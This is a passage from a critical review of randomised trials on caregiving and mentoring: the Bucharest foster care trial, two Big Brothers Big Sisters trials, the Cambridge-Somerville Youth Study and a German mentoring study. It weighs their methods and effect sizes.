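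The team screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 for medical reasons. The other 136 were about 22 months old on average. The team assigned half to foster care and half to "care as usual" by drawing slips of paper with their identifiers from a hat, with siblings on the same slip. Care as usual at first generally meant staying in the institution. The team also recruited 72 children from Bucharest who had never lived in an institution.

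Foster care had only recently become legal in Romania, so the researchers had to build their own network. They advertised, screened applicants and chose 56 families. Each family received a monthly stipend equal to the country's average income per head, and the law required one foster parent to stay at home with the child. According to Syfrah (2008), a website that reproduces the trial's registry entry, social workers visited every week for the first several months, then fortnightly and later monthly. They also ran a support group, consulted American specialists weekly, and encouraged foster parents to commit emotionally to the child as well as meet practical needs.

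### Was it right to draw lots?

The trial left 68 children in institutions that the researchers expected to harm them. The researchers answered this objection by saying that the trial took nothing away from those children. There was very little foster care outside the project, and Romania's Secretary of State for Child Protection wanted data on alternatives to institutions. The child protection authorities made all later decisions about where children lived. Children in the control group could leave for adoption, government foster care or their biological parents whenever the chance came, and the researchers kept no child in an institution for the sake of the study.

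The investigators also argued that they had to assign children at random to learn whether foster care helped. In an interview for AJP Audio (2023), two of the researchers, Lucy King and Kathryn Humphreys, pointed out that adoptive families may choose the children who are already doing best.

This is a good answer to the charge that the trial made the control children worse off, but a weaker justification for following children for years in conditions that the team itself describes as gross neglect.

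### Why the comparison follows the lottery

Many children in both groups later left the placements they had been randomly assigned. As Romania reformed its child protection system, all but 13 of the control children moved into some kind of family by age 18. Of the 65 children in the foster care group whom the team followed up, 37 had left their original foster family.

The researchers use an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares all the children randomly assigned to foster care with all those assigned to care as usual, wherever they later lived. Suppose there were 60 control children, of whom 30 would have an IQ of 80 and 30 an IQ of 60 wherever they lived. If officials found families for the first 30, comparing children by their final home would make family care appear to raise IQ by 20 points, even though it had no effect. The control group as a whole would still average 70, the same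 as a foster care group with the same mix of children.

The results measure what a child gained from being offered a well-supported foster family at about the age of two, compared with a slower and less certain way out of the institution. They do not measure the difference between a family and a whole childhood in an institution, so they probably understate the benefit of a family.

### What changed and by how much

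*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (King, Guyon-Harris and colleagues, 2023) pooled 7,088 scores collected between the ages of 30 months and 18 years. Foster care improved cognitive, physical and brain measures by 0.26 SD overall and reduced psychiatric symptoms by 0.25 SD. The table shows the effects by domain. A negative figure for symptoms means the foster care group had fewer.

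| Outcome | Effect of foster care (SD) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Height, weight and head size | 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 |
| Brain electrical activity | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.29 |
| Not seeking or accepting comfort (reactive attachment disorder) | −0.61 | −0.81 to −0.39 |
| Overfamiliarity with strangers (disinhibited social engagement disorder) | −0.35 | −0.56 to −0.15 |
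| Worry and low mood | −0.22 | −0.42 to −0.03 |
| Aggression and rule-breaking | −0.15 | −0.32 to 0.05 |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.15 |

The largest effects are on attachment, where a caregiver should matter most. But those scores came from whoever was looking after the child, and a foster parent may describe a child more kindly than an institution's employee would. The IQ results do not have this weakness, because psychologists tested the children directly.

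*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports the IQ scores of 95 participants at 18. The foster care group averaged 73.5 and the control group 64.7. Allowing for people too impaired to take the test, the estimated effect was 9 points. That is 0.6 of the usual 15-point standard deviation, but 0.45 of the standard deviation among these participants, whose scores varied much more. After adjustment for the children's development before random assignment, the effect was 7.3 points and barely statistically significant. The groups had differed by 5 to 9 points at earlier ages, so the benefit had not faded, although gains from early programmes often do.

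Young people who had never lived in an institution averaged 94.8, so foster care closed about 9 of the 30 points between them and the control group. The remaining gap cannot all be attributed to the institutions, because the two groups came from different families and had different starts in life. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (Mens, Jopling and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 per cent of the institutionalised children had a low birth weight, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

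The effects on behaviour took longer to appear. King and colleagues found almost no effect on aggression and rule-breaking in early childhood, but a moderate one in adolescence. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*, a 2024 follow-up, reports that foster care also lowered irritability at 16. Wade and colleagues report that the foster care group still had more psychiatric symptoms than never-institutionalised children at 8, 12 and 16.

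*Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, a review, describes the trial's findings at age 12 on callous and unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt or concern for others. Average scores did not differ significantly between the groups, but control children were 7.2 times more likely to score above a cut-off. The evidence for this benefit is fragile, because the benefit appears only when researchers divide the scores in two and the trial was small. It was stronger for boys, whereas the benefit to IQ was larger for girls, so the trial does not repeat the simple pattern on Kauai, where support mattered more for boys.

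The investigators also counted how many children were functioning well overall at age 12, a measure close to the definition of resilience. In the foster care group 56 per cent were, compared with 23 per cent of the control group. Because the children were assigned to the groups at random, this difference supports the causal claim more directly than a simple count of resilient children could. It is less useful for prediction, since 44 per cent of the children assigned to foster care were still not doing well.

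### Stress, self-control and the brain

For *Causal effects of the early caregiving environment* (2015), McLaughlin, Sheridan and colleagues gave a speech test and other mildly stressful tasks to 91 of the trial's children when they were about 13. The control group's cortisol, heart and blood pressure responses were muted. The foster care group responded more strongly and more like children who had never lived in an institution, although their cortisol response was still smaller than those children's.

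In this trial, better care produced a larger stress response, and Hackman and colleagues had found a link in the same direction without random assignment. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that without a caregiver, a small child's stress system may be overactive for so long that it later stops responding properly. That would fit the Harvard working paper's account, but stress responses at age 13 cannot show whether the system was overactive in infancy.

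The trial gives mixed support to the working paper's other idea, that responsive adults teach children to plan and control themselves. Wade and colleagues report that foster care had little effect on performance in tests of memory and mental control between ages 8 and 16. But parents, other carers and teachers reported that everyday self-control grew more in the foster care group, which had caught up with never-institutionalised children by 16.

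The results for the brain are mixed too. The pooled analysis found no overall effect on the one type of brainwave it examined. *Early deprivation alters structural brain development from middle childhood to adolescence* (Sheridan, Mukerji and colleagues, 2022) found effects on the brain's structure, mainly in the prefrontal cortex and in the white matter that connects different regions. It is not clear how much these changes matter in daily life.

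*Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* also tested whether foster care buffered children against the effects of stressful events in adolescence. In the control group, these events went with more aggression and rule-breaking, and foster care weakened the link. This is unusually good evidence of buffering, because a lottery decided which children got a foster caregiver. But the stressful events were not randomised, and the foster care group had somewhat fewer of the kind that young people help to cause.

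### Early adulthood

Megan Hare of Tulane University and her colleagues assessed practical skills such as communication and self-care in 93 of the participants when they were nearly 19, according to Hedrih. The foster care group performed on average like people aged 15.2, and the control group like people aged 12.5. Both groups were well behind people who had never lived in an institution.

Foster care did not improve every outcome. Mens and colleagues found that, at about age 22, the foster care group had a higher body mass index and larger waists than the control group, though blood pressure did not differ. The researchers think that children who had been underfed or stressed may have gained weight quickly once they had better food and care. The registry lists further assessments at age 21, including brain scans and psychiatric interviews, which are expected to finish in March 2027.

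### How early, and for how long

Children entered their foster families between 7 and 33 months of age, so the team could look for a sensitive period, a stage of development when experience has an especially strong effect. McLaughlin and colleagues found that foster care affected cortisol responses only in children placed before 24 months, and the branch of the nervous system that calms the heart only in those placed before 18 months. The foster care group had fewer than 50 children, so these cut-offs are rough guides at best.

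Humphreys and colleagues also found that IQ at 18 was about 0.8 points lower for each month that placement was delayed. At that rate, a year's delay would correspond to an IQ about 10 points lower, roughly the amount children gained from being randomly assigned to foster care, but the margin of error runs from almost zero to about 20 points. In the pooled analysis, the advantage of earlier placement across cognitive, physical and brain measures shrank with age and was no longer significant at 16. For psychiatric symptoms, the advantage was small in early childhood and gone by age 8.

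The lottery decided which children got a foster family, but not how old they were at the time. Age at placement depended mostly on when the child was born, so comparing children placed at different ages is fairer than most comparisons. Still, no family had taken the children who remained in an institution at 30 months, perhaps for a reason. The trial also provides little evidence about the first six months of life, because no child in it reached a foster family that early. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, a review, describes the English and Romanian Adoptees study, which followed 165 children adopted from Romanian institutions at up to 42 months. Wade and colleagues report that children adopted before six months later usually had no more psychiatric symptoms than other children.

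Staying with the same foster family seemed to matter more as the children grew up. In early and middle childhood, King and colleagues found no significant difference between children still with their first foster family and those who had left it. By adolescence, those who had stayed scored 0.37 SD higher on the cognitive, physical and brain measures and 0.25 SD lower on psychiatric symptoms.

The researchers did not randomise stability, so this is uncertain support for the word "stable" in the slogan. Foster parents may be more likely to give up a child who is aggressive or struggling at school, in which case the child's problems caused the move. The two groups had similar IQs and symptoms before placement, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because problems that began at 6 or 10 would not have shown at 22 months. *Science Into Policy for the Benefit of Children*,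 an editorial on the pooled analysis, urges authorities to avoid placement breakdowns wherever possible. That is sensible for other reasons, but the trial cannot show how much avoiding breakdowns would improve children's IQ or mental health.

### How much of the change was the caregiver?

Foster care gave each child a devoted adult, but it also took the child out of the institution, so food, toys, conversation, neighbours and later schools could all change too. Humphreys and colleagues tried to find out what had raised IQ. They had filmed children with their preferred caregivers at 30 and 42 months, and rated how sensitive, warm and stimulating the adults were. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, the quality of care accounted for 49 per cent of the gain in IQ, and the security of the child's attachment accounted for 71 per cent.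 The two shares overlap, so they can add up to more than 100 per cent.

Height, weight and head size did not explain the gain, which counts against better nutrition as the main cause. The trial assigned children to groups at random, but it did not randomize the quality of care within each group, so alert toddlers may have attracted better care, as sociable babies did on Kauai. The caregiver probably caused much of the benefit, but the mediation analysis does not prove it.

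The trial is strong evidence that very young children need a committed caregiver, and that providing one can improve their lives for at least 16 years. It is weak evidence that a small good influence can outweigh a bad setting, because the foster care group no longer lived in the bad setting. If anything, the results suggest that a short time in a bad setting can have effects that years of better care don't fully reverse. The foster care group had spent less than two years on average in an institution before placement, and more than three quarters were living in some kind of family at each follow-up from age 8 to 16. At 18, their average IQ was still 21 points below that of the never-institutionalised group, although differences in family background and birth weight probably account for part of the gap.

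To test whether one adult can outweigh the setting, researchers would have had to leave the children in the institution and give some of them a regular visitor or a nurse of their own. Zeanah and colleagues found a link between care and attachment inside the institutions, which suggests that this might have helped, but that link is open to the same doubt. Mentoring programmes come closer to such a test, since they add a few hours with one more adult without changing the child's home or school.

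## Two American mentoring trials with opposite results

Two famous American trials of mentoring seem to contradict each other. In the 1990s, children offered a mentor by Big Brothers Big Sisters did better in several ways than children on its waiting list. In an older trial near Boston, boys who were visited for years by a friendly counsellor were worse off on several measures by middle age than boys who got no visits.

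### Big Brothers Big Sisters

Big Brothers Big Sisters, the largest mentoring organisation in the United States, pairs adult volunteers with children, most of them from single-parent homes. Its staff screen the volunteers and keep in monthly contact with each pair for the first year. *Making a Difference* (Tierney, Grossman and Resch, 1995) reported a randomised trial that the organisation had commissioned. Emmy Werner was one of the trial's advisers, and the researchers cited her work, along with Rutter's and Garmezy's, as a reason to expect that children with caring adults would do better.

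The 1,138 children had applied to agencies in eight cities, and most were between 10 and 14. About 90 per cent lived with only one parent. Forty per cent came from families with a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and caseworkers believed that 27 per cent had suffered abuse. Half of the children, chosen at random, became eligible for a mentor immediately. The other half went on a waiting list for 18 months, which was no longer than many boys at these agencies already waited. Interviewers spoke to 959 of the children again after the 18 months.

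The agencies found a mentor for 78 per cent of the children in the mentoring group. By the final interview, these matches had lasted almost 12 months on average, with about three four-hour meetings a month, or roughly 144 hours in total. The pairs ate out, went to films or played games, and the agencies told volunteers not to act as tutors. In *The Long-Term Impacts of Mentors*, Bell and Petkova (2023) estimate that a typical pair had spent about 220 hours together by the time the relationship ended, about 3 per cent of the time an average parent spends with a child.

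The table compares the whole mentoring group, including the children who never got a mentor, with the whole waiting-list group.

| Outcome after 18 months | Waiting list | Mentoring group |
|---|---|---|
| Started using illegal drugs | 11.5% | 6.2% |
| Started drinking alcohol | 26.7% | 19.4% |
| Times the child hit someone in the past year | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Times the child skipped a day of school | 0.9 | 0.4 |
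| Times the child lied to a parent | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| School grades (average, out of 4) | 2.63 | 2.71 |

Tierney and colleagues described the first result as a 46 per cent reduction in the likelihood of starting to use drugs. The absolute reduction was about 5 percentage points, so an agency would have to offer mentors to 19 children to prevent one from starting within 18 months. The differences in alcohol use and grades were only weakly significant.

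Children in the mentoring group also trusted their parents more. But they did not think better of themselves or feel more popular, and they stole, damaged property, got into fights and smoked about as often as the others. They spent no more time on homework or reading, and did not go to more plays, museums and sports events overall, although parents and staff often named such outings as a main attraction of the programme.

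Mentoring improved school attendance only for girls. Girls on the waiting list skipped an average of 1.45 days, compared with 0.23 days for girls in the mentoring group, while boys in both groups skipped slightly more than half a day. On Kauai, having a teacher as a mentor predicted success better for boys than for girls. These are different outcomes in different places, but together they give little reason to expect mentors to help one sex more than the other.

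Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Big Brothers Big Sisters Community-Based Mentoring* (2026), a review by a philanthropic organisation, counts 48 outcomes in the trial, eight of which showed a significant benefit. If the programme did nothing, about 2.4 of the 48 tests (48 × 0.05) should reach significance by chance, and only half of those would favour the programme.

Bell and Petkova reanalysed the answers to 21 questions about behaviour. Only three differences were individually significant, but at least 18 favoured the mentoring group. To see how often luck alone would produce such a lopsided result, they shuffled the labels "mentoring" and "waiting list" among the children 10,000 times. Only three shuffles produced one, so the two groups did answer differently. But both the children and the interviewers knew who had a mentor, and a grateful child may describe better behaviour than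 a disappointed one. Researchers in a later German trial reduced this problem by watching how children behaved in games with real rewards.

### Tax records two decades later

Bell and Petkova linked 883 of the 959 participants to American tax records and tracked them to about age 30. Colleges and some vocational schools file a tax form for each student. The records included such a form for 61 per cent of the mentoring group and 51 per cent of the waiting-list group, a difference of 10 points with a margin of error from about 3 to 16. This is stronger evidence than the interviews because participants' gratitude can't affect the forms, although the forms record enrolment, not graduation. The mentoring group had also married more often (43 per cent against 37) and had fewer births as teenagers (26 per cent against 31), but both differences could be due to chance.

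Between the ages of 25 and 30, the mentoring group earned an average of about $1,600 a year less than the waiting-list group, which averaged $16,400. The margin of error includes both a loss of 28 per cent and a gain of 17 per cent. About 7 per cent of each group were in a state or federal prison at some point between 2011 and 2014.

Children on the waiting list could get a mentor after the 18 months, but few seem to have done so. In a later survey of 296 participants, an estimated 57 per cent of the mentoring group and 8.5 per cent of the waiting-list group had ever had a match that lasted a year, a difference of about 0.48. If these longer matches produced the whole 10-point gain in college attendance, each would have raised a child's chance of attending by about 10 ÷ 0.48 = 21 points. That is a large effect for a few outings a month, which suggests that the true gain is towards the lower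 end of the margin of error.

For a firmer answer on earnings, Bell and Petkova used the Boston agency's records of 4,067 applicants, nearly all of them boys. Those who got a mentor earned about 20 per cent more in their early twenties than applicants from similar families and the same neighbourhoods who did not. But the agency's staff chose who got a mentor, rather than assigning mentors at random. They relied partly on detailed notes about each child that the agency later destroyed, so the researchers could not adjust for everything the staff had known. Bell and Petkova point out that the same method yields a 7-point gain in college attendance, close to the randomised result. That supports the estimate for college, but the method could still be wrong about earnings, and the randomised data show no sign of higher earnings.

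### A larger trial from 2018

In 2018 a second team began a trial of the same programme. *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Effects of the Big Brothers Big Sisters* (DuBois, Herrera and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,353 young people from 17 agencies. Three quarters could have a mentor as soon as the agency found one, and the rest had to wait four years. The agencies found mentors for 68 per cent of the mentoring group, and the first match lasted 22.5 months on average. The team named four main outcomes in advance, so they could not pick the most favourable ones afterwards.

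| Outcome at four years | Waiting list | Mentoring group |
|---|---|---|
| Violent behaviour in the past 2.5 years | 43.0% | 29.6% |
| Property offences in the past 2.5 years | 34.1% | 26.4% |
| Repeated substance use in the past 6 months | 31.4% | 18.2% |
| Any arrest since the start | 13.4% | 9.4% |

The differences in violence and substance use remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The difference in property offences did not, and the difference in arrests was not significant even before correction. Of the four outcomes, only arrests came from official records. On one of the many secondary outcomes, 16.6 per cent of the mentoring group reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 28.4 per cent of the control group.

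A larger share of the mentoring group failed to answer the later surveys. The researchers had reports on violence for about 75 per cent of that group, against 84 per cent of the waiting-list group. If those extra missing children, about 90 of them, had all been violent, the rate in the mentoring group would be about 37 per cent instead of 29.6, still below the waiting-list group's 43. Uneven dropout could therefore explain half of the gap or slightly more, but probably not all of it.

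The two groups did not differ significantly in whether they had an adult outside the family with whom to discuss the future, which is odd because a mentor should be such an adult. But only a fifth of the mentoring group still had a match after four years, and some children on the waiting list may have found such an adult themselves. If the mentoring group had hardly any more adults to turn to by then, the drop in violence must come from something the mentors had done earlier, or from a difference in how the two groups answered.

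DuBois chairs the research advisory committee of Big Brothers Big Sisters, and the organisation has paid both lead researchers as consultants, although it had no control over the report. Arnold Ventures, which paid for the second trial, calls the evidence from the two trials "highly promising but not definitive". That seems fair, at least for substance use, where the two trials' results were in the same direction.

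### Matches that end early

In the 1990s trial, 149 of the 378 matches had ended by the 18-month interview. Citing a 2002 paper by Grossman and Rhodes, Bell and Petkova note that an unsuccessful match could harm a child by weakening the child's trust in others. They also found in the Boston records that outcomes varied with how long a match had lasted.

Neither trial randomly assigned how long matches lasted, so comparing long and short matches doesn't establish that long ones help and short ones hurt. Volunteers may give up sooner on a child who is sullen or never turns up. Short matches would then look harmful even if they had no effect, much as the adults seemed to help in the earlier example of easygoing and difficult children. The main results of both trials avoid this problem because they include every child in the mentoring group, however the match turned out.

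How long matches last also depends on the programme. Tierney and colleagues describe six schemes that used college students as mentors, with little screening or supervision. Only 57 per cent of the pairs met with any regularity. In two schemes for young offenders, mentors missed more than a third of their weekly meetings. Youth Today's *The Study That Ignited or Diluted Mentoring* (2007) suggests that the 1995 report may be the "most influential, most cited and most misused study in youth work", and describes it as a key factor in mentoring's spread across the country. When the research organisation behind the trial reissued the report in 2000, its president warned that the report did not show that mentoring in general is effective.

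### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and professor of social ethics at Harvard, planned the older trial in the 1930s to test an idea very close to the claim about caring adults. The idea was that a boy heading for trouble could avoid a life of crime if a devoted person outside his family gave him "consistent emotional support, friendship, and timely guidance" (Gottfredson, 2010, *Deviancy training*).

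The boys were 5 to 13 years old and lived in working-class parts of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts. About half had a reputation for being difficult. Cabot's staff included average boys as the other half so that taking part would not mark anyone as a delinquent. According to *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022), psychologists rated the boys on 142 variables, from health and intelligence to aggressiveness and the father's job, and sorted 650 of them into 325 closely matched pairs. With a few exceptions, a coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get a counsellor.

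The counsellors were paid, and most had trained as social workers. They visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They took the boys on trips, helped them with reading and arithmetic, advised their parents, arranged medical care, and sent almost half of the boys to summer camp. The other boy in each pair received no special help. Wartime shortages led the staff to cut the number of pairs to 253 in 1942 and to close the programme at the end of 1945.

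The first two follow-ups found neither benefit nor harm. By 1948, 96 of the 325 counselled boys and 92 of their partners had appeared in court. By 1956, among the remaining 253 pairs, 107 counselled men and 95 of their partners had been convicted of a serious crime, but the counselled men had slightly fewer convictions in total (315 against 344).

Joan McCord, a criminologist who had worked on the 1956 follow-up, began tracing the men again in 1975, when they were in their forties. Two thirds of the counselled men who returned her questionnaire said that the programme had helped them, for example by keeping them out of trouble. But in the official records, equal numbers from each group had a criminal conviction, and among men with a criminal record, 78 per cent of the counselled group had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67 per cent of the others. Relying only on the men's memories,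 as the British surveys did with their participants, would have suggested that the counsellors had done a lot of good.

Other results that McCord published in 1978 were also worse for the counselled men. They reported more alcoholism and stress-related illness, and 29 per cent of them had white-collar or professional jobs, against 43 per cent of the others. Those treated in mental hospitals had more serious diagnoses. In each group 9.5 per cent had died, but the counselled men who had died were six years younger at death on average. The groups did not differ on many other measures, including satisfaction with life, and no objective measure showed a benefit from the counselling.

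Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years*, traced the men's deaths up to the end of 2017, when 446 of the 506 were known to have died. The median age at death was 69 among the counselled men and 70 among the others. Eighteen counselled men and 14 of the others died before 40. Over the whole follow-up, the counselled men's death rate was 18 per cent higher, with a margin of error from 2 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. Welsh and colleagues conclude that the harm McCord saw in middle age did not persist. The figures are also consistent with a small lasting harm, and they provide no evidence that counselling lengthened the men's lives.

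### Why the counselled men may have done worse

McCord's best-known explanation is that the summer camps caused the harm. Dishion, McCord and Poulin (1999) argue in *When interventions harm* that teenagers who spend time together can train one another in bad behaviour by laughing at and admiring stories of rule-breaking. Boys whom the counsellors had sent to camp only once did no worse than their partners, but among boys who had gone more than once, bad outcomes were about ten times as likely as among their partners.

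The camp result is less convincing than its size suggests. The counsellors, rather than the coin toss, decided who went to camp, and they may have sent the boys who were already getting into trouble. Those boys' partners had been similar to them years earlier, but had not been chosen for camp. The study also has no record of what the boys said to one another at camp.

Gottfredson observed the process directly in after-school programmes. Pupils encouraged one another's talk of rule-breaking, mostly when there was little organised activity, and violence was also more common at those times. More adult supervision did not cancel out this encouragement. If the same was true at the camps, a boy's counsellor may have had less influence on him than the dozen other boys did.

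But adult attention can have mixed results even in programmes without camps. Gottfredson also ran a trial in seven South Carolina schools in the early 1980s, in which specialists counselled struggling pupils and helped them with their work about twice a month. Of the final-year pupils in the programme, 76 per cent graduated, compared with 42 per cent of those not chosen in the lottery. Yet the pupils in the programme reported more involvement with drugs.

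McCord had earlier suggested that the boys came to depend on help and resented losing it, or began to see themselves as people who needed it. She also suggested that the counsellors' middle-class values might have clashed with those of the boys' families, or that the programme might have raised hopes that the boys' later lives did not fulfil. She found some support only for this last explanation, since the counselled men were more often dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages. This support is weak because men with worse jobs have reason to be dissatisfied whatever they once hoped for. She had no direct measure of dependence, so that explanation remains untested.

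The cuts of 1942 may also have contributed. Gottfredson reports that the staff dropped boys who needed little help and kept the difficult ones. Each dropped boy's partner in the comparison group was dropped too, regardless of how he was doing. The counselled group would then have lost some of its successes while the comparison group lost a more ordinary mix of boys, which would make the counselling look harmful even if it had no effect. Welsh and colleagues list other reasons for dropping boys, such as distance and poor cooperation, and note that the remaining groups did not differ significantly in background. They also cite Gottfredson's earlier observation that the small differences in background favoured the comparison group on 19 of 20 measures. In the 1948 court records, which cover all 325 pairs, the two groups were almost level.

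Chance is also a plausible explanation for the apparent harm. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, and the six-year difference in age at death is based on about 24 deaths in each group. The findings about jobs and stress-related illness come from a questionnaire that fewer than half of the men returned. In her 1978 analysis, McCord did not compare each man with his matched partner, but she did in a later one and still found harm. The criminologists David Farrington and David Hawkins have since suggested that the harmful effects may have been rather weak.

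The evidence that the counselling hurt the boys is therefore weak. Four follow-ups over more than 70 years found no lasting benefit, which is much stronger evidence that it failed to help them. This lack of benefit matters more for the claim about caring adults, because these boys had regular visits from a friendly adult for far longer than most children in Big Brothers Big Sisters did.

### How far the trials disagree

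Much of the contrast between the programmes comes from what the researchers measured. The good results for drugs and violence in Big Brothers Big Sisters come from what children and parents reported, and the Cambridge-Somerville men also spoke well of their programme. The two trials' results differ less in official records.

| Outcome in official records | Comparison group | Mentored or counselled group |
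|---|---|---|
| Cambridge-Somerville: appeared in court by 1948 | 28% | 30% |
| Cambridge-Somerville: convicted of a serious crime by 1956 | 38% | 42% |
| Big Brothers Big Sisters, 1990s trial: in prison, 2011–2014 | 7% | 7% |
| Big Brothers Big Sisters, 2018 trial: arrested within four years | 13% | 9% |
| Big Brothers Big Sisters, 1990s trial: ever enrolled in college | 51% | 61% |

None of the differences in crime is statistically significant. DuBois and colleagues describe two recent trials of other mentoring programmes, one with 245 teenagers known to child welfare services and one with more than 550 young people at YMCAs. Both found slightly fewer court charges or arrests among mentored youth, but neither difference was significant. Mentors may prevent a little crime, but none of these trials has shown it in official records. The difference in college attendance is significant, but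 the Cambridge-Somerville researchers did not report a comparable figure.

Differences between the programmes themselves may also matter. Families apply to Big Brothers Big Sisters, and both the parent and the child have to want a mentor. In Cambridge and Somerville, schools, churches and the police referred most of the boys. A Big Brothers Big Sisters volunteer might take a child to the cinema, whereas the Cambridge and Somerville caseworkers visited the home, advised the mother and kept detailed notes. We cannot tell from only two programmes, half a century apart, which of these differences matter.

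### Typical effects, and mentors whom children find themselves

DuBois and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of mentoring programmes, from 2011 and 2019, and call the evidence on social skills, school and risky behaviour encouraging on the whole. They warn that many evaluations were not randomised, that programmes often included other kinds of help, and that most studies were small and covered a single site.

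The large trials give a better idea of what a well-run programme can do. Statisticians often multiply the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by 0.55 to convert yes-or-no outcomes into approximate differences in standard deviations, so that they can be compared with other effects. In the 2018 trial, the differences are 0.40 SD for substance use, 0.32 for violence, 0.22 for arrests and 0.20 for property offences. In the 1990s trial, they are 0.37 for starting drugs, 0.23 for starting alcohol and 0.22 for going to college. Apart from arrests, these are among the outcomes that improved most clearly. The average across all measured outcomes would be lower, because many hardly changed.

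Most of the adults in the resilience studies were what researchers call natural mentors, people the children already knew, such as an aunt or a favourite teacher. Bell and Petkova suggest that mentors assigned by an agency may be as effective. They compare their 10-point gain in college attendance with the 9.4-point gain that Kraft, Bolves and Hurd (2023) estimated, partly by comparing twins, for American teenagers who had found a mentor at school.

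The two figures are not closely comparable. The 10 points are the effect of being offered a mentor, while the 9.4 points are the difference associated with having one. About a fifth of the children offered a mentor had not received one by the 18-month interview. The children who applied to Big Brothers Big Sisters were also mostly poor, and the margin of error around their result runs from a small gain to a very large one.

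Selection is also a problem for the figure on natural mentors, because keen pupils attract teachers' help, as they did on Kauai. Even between twins, a teacher may have noticed one because he was the keener student. If so, the effect of natural mentors is smaller than 9.4 points, and the mentoring trials, which assigned mentors at random, give the more trustworthy estimate of what an added adult can do.

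An assigned mentor also reaches children who would not attract one, such as the shy or irritable children about whom the Kauai study revealed little. Parents or caseworkers thought that 44 per cent of the children in the 1990s trial had poor social skills. Tierney and colleagues divide their results by sex and race but not by social skills, so it is unclear whether these children gained as much as the others. Helen Witmer, who carried out the first evaluation in Cambridge and Somerville, thought that the boys who benefited most already had other people and strengths to draw on, and that the counselling seemed to harm many of the most troubled. McCord's later data did not confirm that the effect depended on how troubled a boy was at the start.

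## A German trial of mentoring and children's prosociality

A team of economists in Germany asked whether a mentor could change how a child treats other people, whereas the American researchers mostly asked whether mentors kept children out of trouble or got them to college. The economists studied prosociality, meaning altruism, trust and considerate behaviour towards others, and measured it partly by watching what children did with rewards they could keep or give away.

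### A year with a Baloo

"Balu und Du" ("Baloo and You") is a German charity founded in 2002 and named after the bear who looks after the boy Mowgli in *The Jungle Book*. It pairs a primary-school child with a volunteer, usually a university student, one afternoon a week for up to a year. The pairs cook, play football, visit the zoo or just talk, and there is no set curriculum. Mentors write a weekly online diary, and paid coordinators read and comment on it and meet the mentors every fortnight. The programme costs about 1,000 euros per child.

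*Malleability of Preferences for Honesty* (Abeler, Falk and Kosse, 2021), a follow-up of the same children, reports that the researchers invited 14,451 families with young children in Bonn and Cologne to take part in 2011. Only 1,626 families, or 11 per cent, were willing. The researchers classed a family as having low socio-economic status if it met at least one of three conditions: an income in the bottom 30 per cent nationally, no parent with the school certificate needed for university, or a parent living without a partner. From these families, 590 eligible children, nearly eight years old on average, completed a first interview. The researchers then randomly chose 212 to be offered a mentor and kept the other 378 as controls. They also interviewed 122 children from families that met none of the three conditions, and these children did not get mentors.

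About a quarter of the 212 children offered a mentor never got one, mostly because there were too few volunteers, though a press statement from ECONtribute, the research cluster behind the study, says all 212 took part (*Mentoring improves educational outcomes for socially disadvantaged children*, 2026). The main results compare everyone who was offered a mentor with all the controls, as in the American trials. *The Formation of Prosociality* (Kosse, Deckers and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 494 of the 590 children soon after the programme and 411 two years later. Children in one group were no more likely to drop out than those in the other, and those who dropped out had not been noticeably more or less prosocial at the start.

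### Stars, trust and mothers' opinions

To measure altruism, the interviewers used three "dictator games", in which one player decides alone how to divide something and the other has to accept it. The children divided paper stars, which they could later exchange for toys. In the first game they could keep two stars, or keep one and give one to a local child they did not know. In the second they split six stars with a child in a nearby town. In the third they split six with a child in Africa who had few toys and could not live with their parents. The choices had real consequences because charities in Bonn, Cologne and Togo passed on toys to other children. On average the children gave away 39 per cent of the stars.

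Games like these show what a child does when generosity means giving up something small but real, not whether the same child is kind to a younger brother or admits to breaking a window. The interviewer also explained the game and could see the result, so a child who had learned to please friendly young adults might give more for that reason.

The trial measured trust by how far the children agreed with three statements, such as that one can rely on other people "even if one does not know them well". Trust in this sense is a belief about others rather than a value. A child who has spent a year with a kind stranger has good reason to think better of strangers, even without becoming any kinder.

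Finally, mothers rated how considerate and helpful their children were in everyday life. A mother sees far more of her child than an interviewer does, but she knows whether the child had a mentor. She may also miss small changes or judge the child by her own demanding standard. The average rating was already 5.8 out of 7.

The interviewers did not know which group a child was in, nobody mentioned the programme during the interviews, and the mentors did not know what the researchers were measuring. These precautions make the results more trustworthy than the self-reports in the Big Brothers Big Sisters trials, although the children still knew whether they had been given a mentor.

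### What changed

After the programme, children offered a mentor scored 0.27 SD higher than controls on a combined score that weighted the three measures equally, with a margin of error from about 0.09 to 0.46. The table shows each measure separately. These estimates account for the higher chance of being offered a mentor in Bonn, which had more volunteers.

| Measure | Effect (SD) | Effect in the original units |
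|---|---|---|
| Share of stars given away | 0.20 | 3 percentage points |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 0.24 | 0.18 points |
| Mother's rating, from 1 to 7 | 0.11 | 0.1 points |
| Combined score | 0.29 | – |

The effect on altruism was statistically significant, but the effect on mothers' ratings was not. The altruism effect was modest, equivalent to one child in five giving away one more star in a game with six stars.

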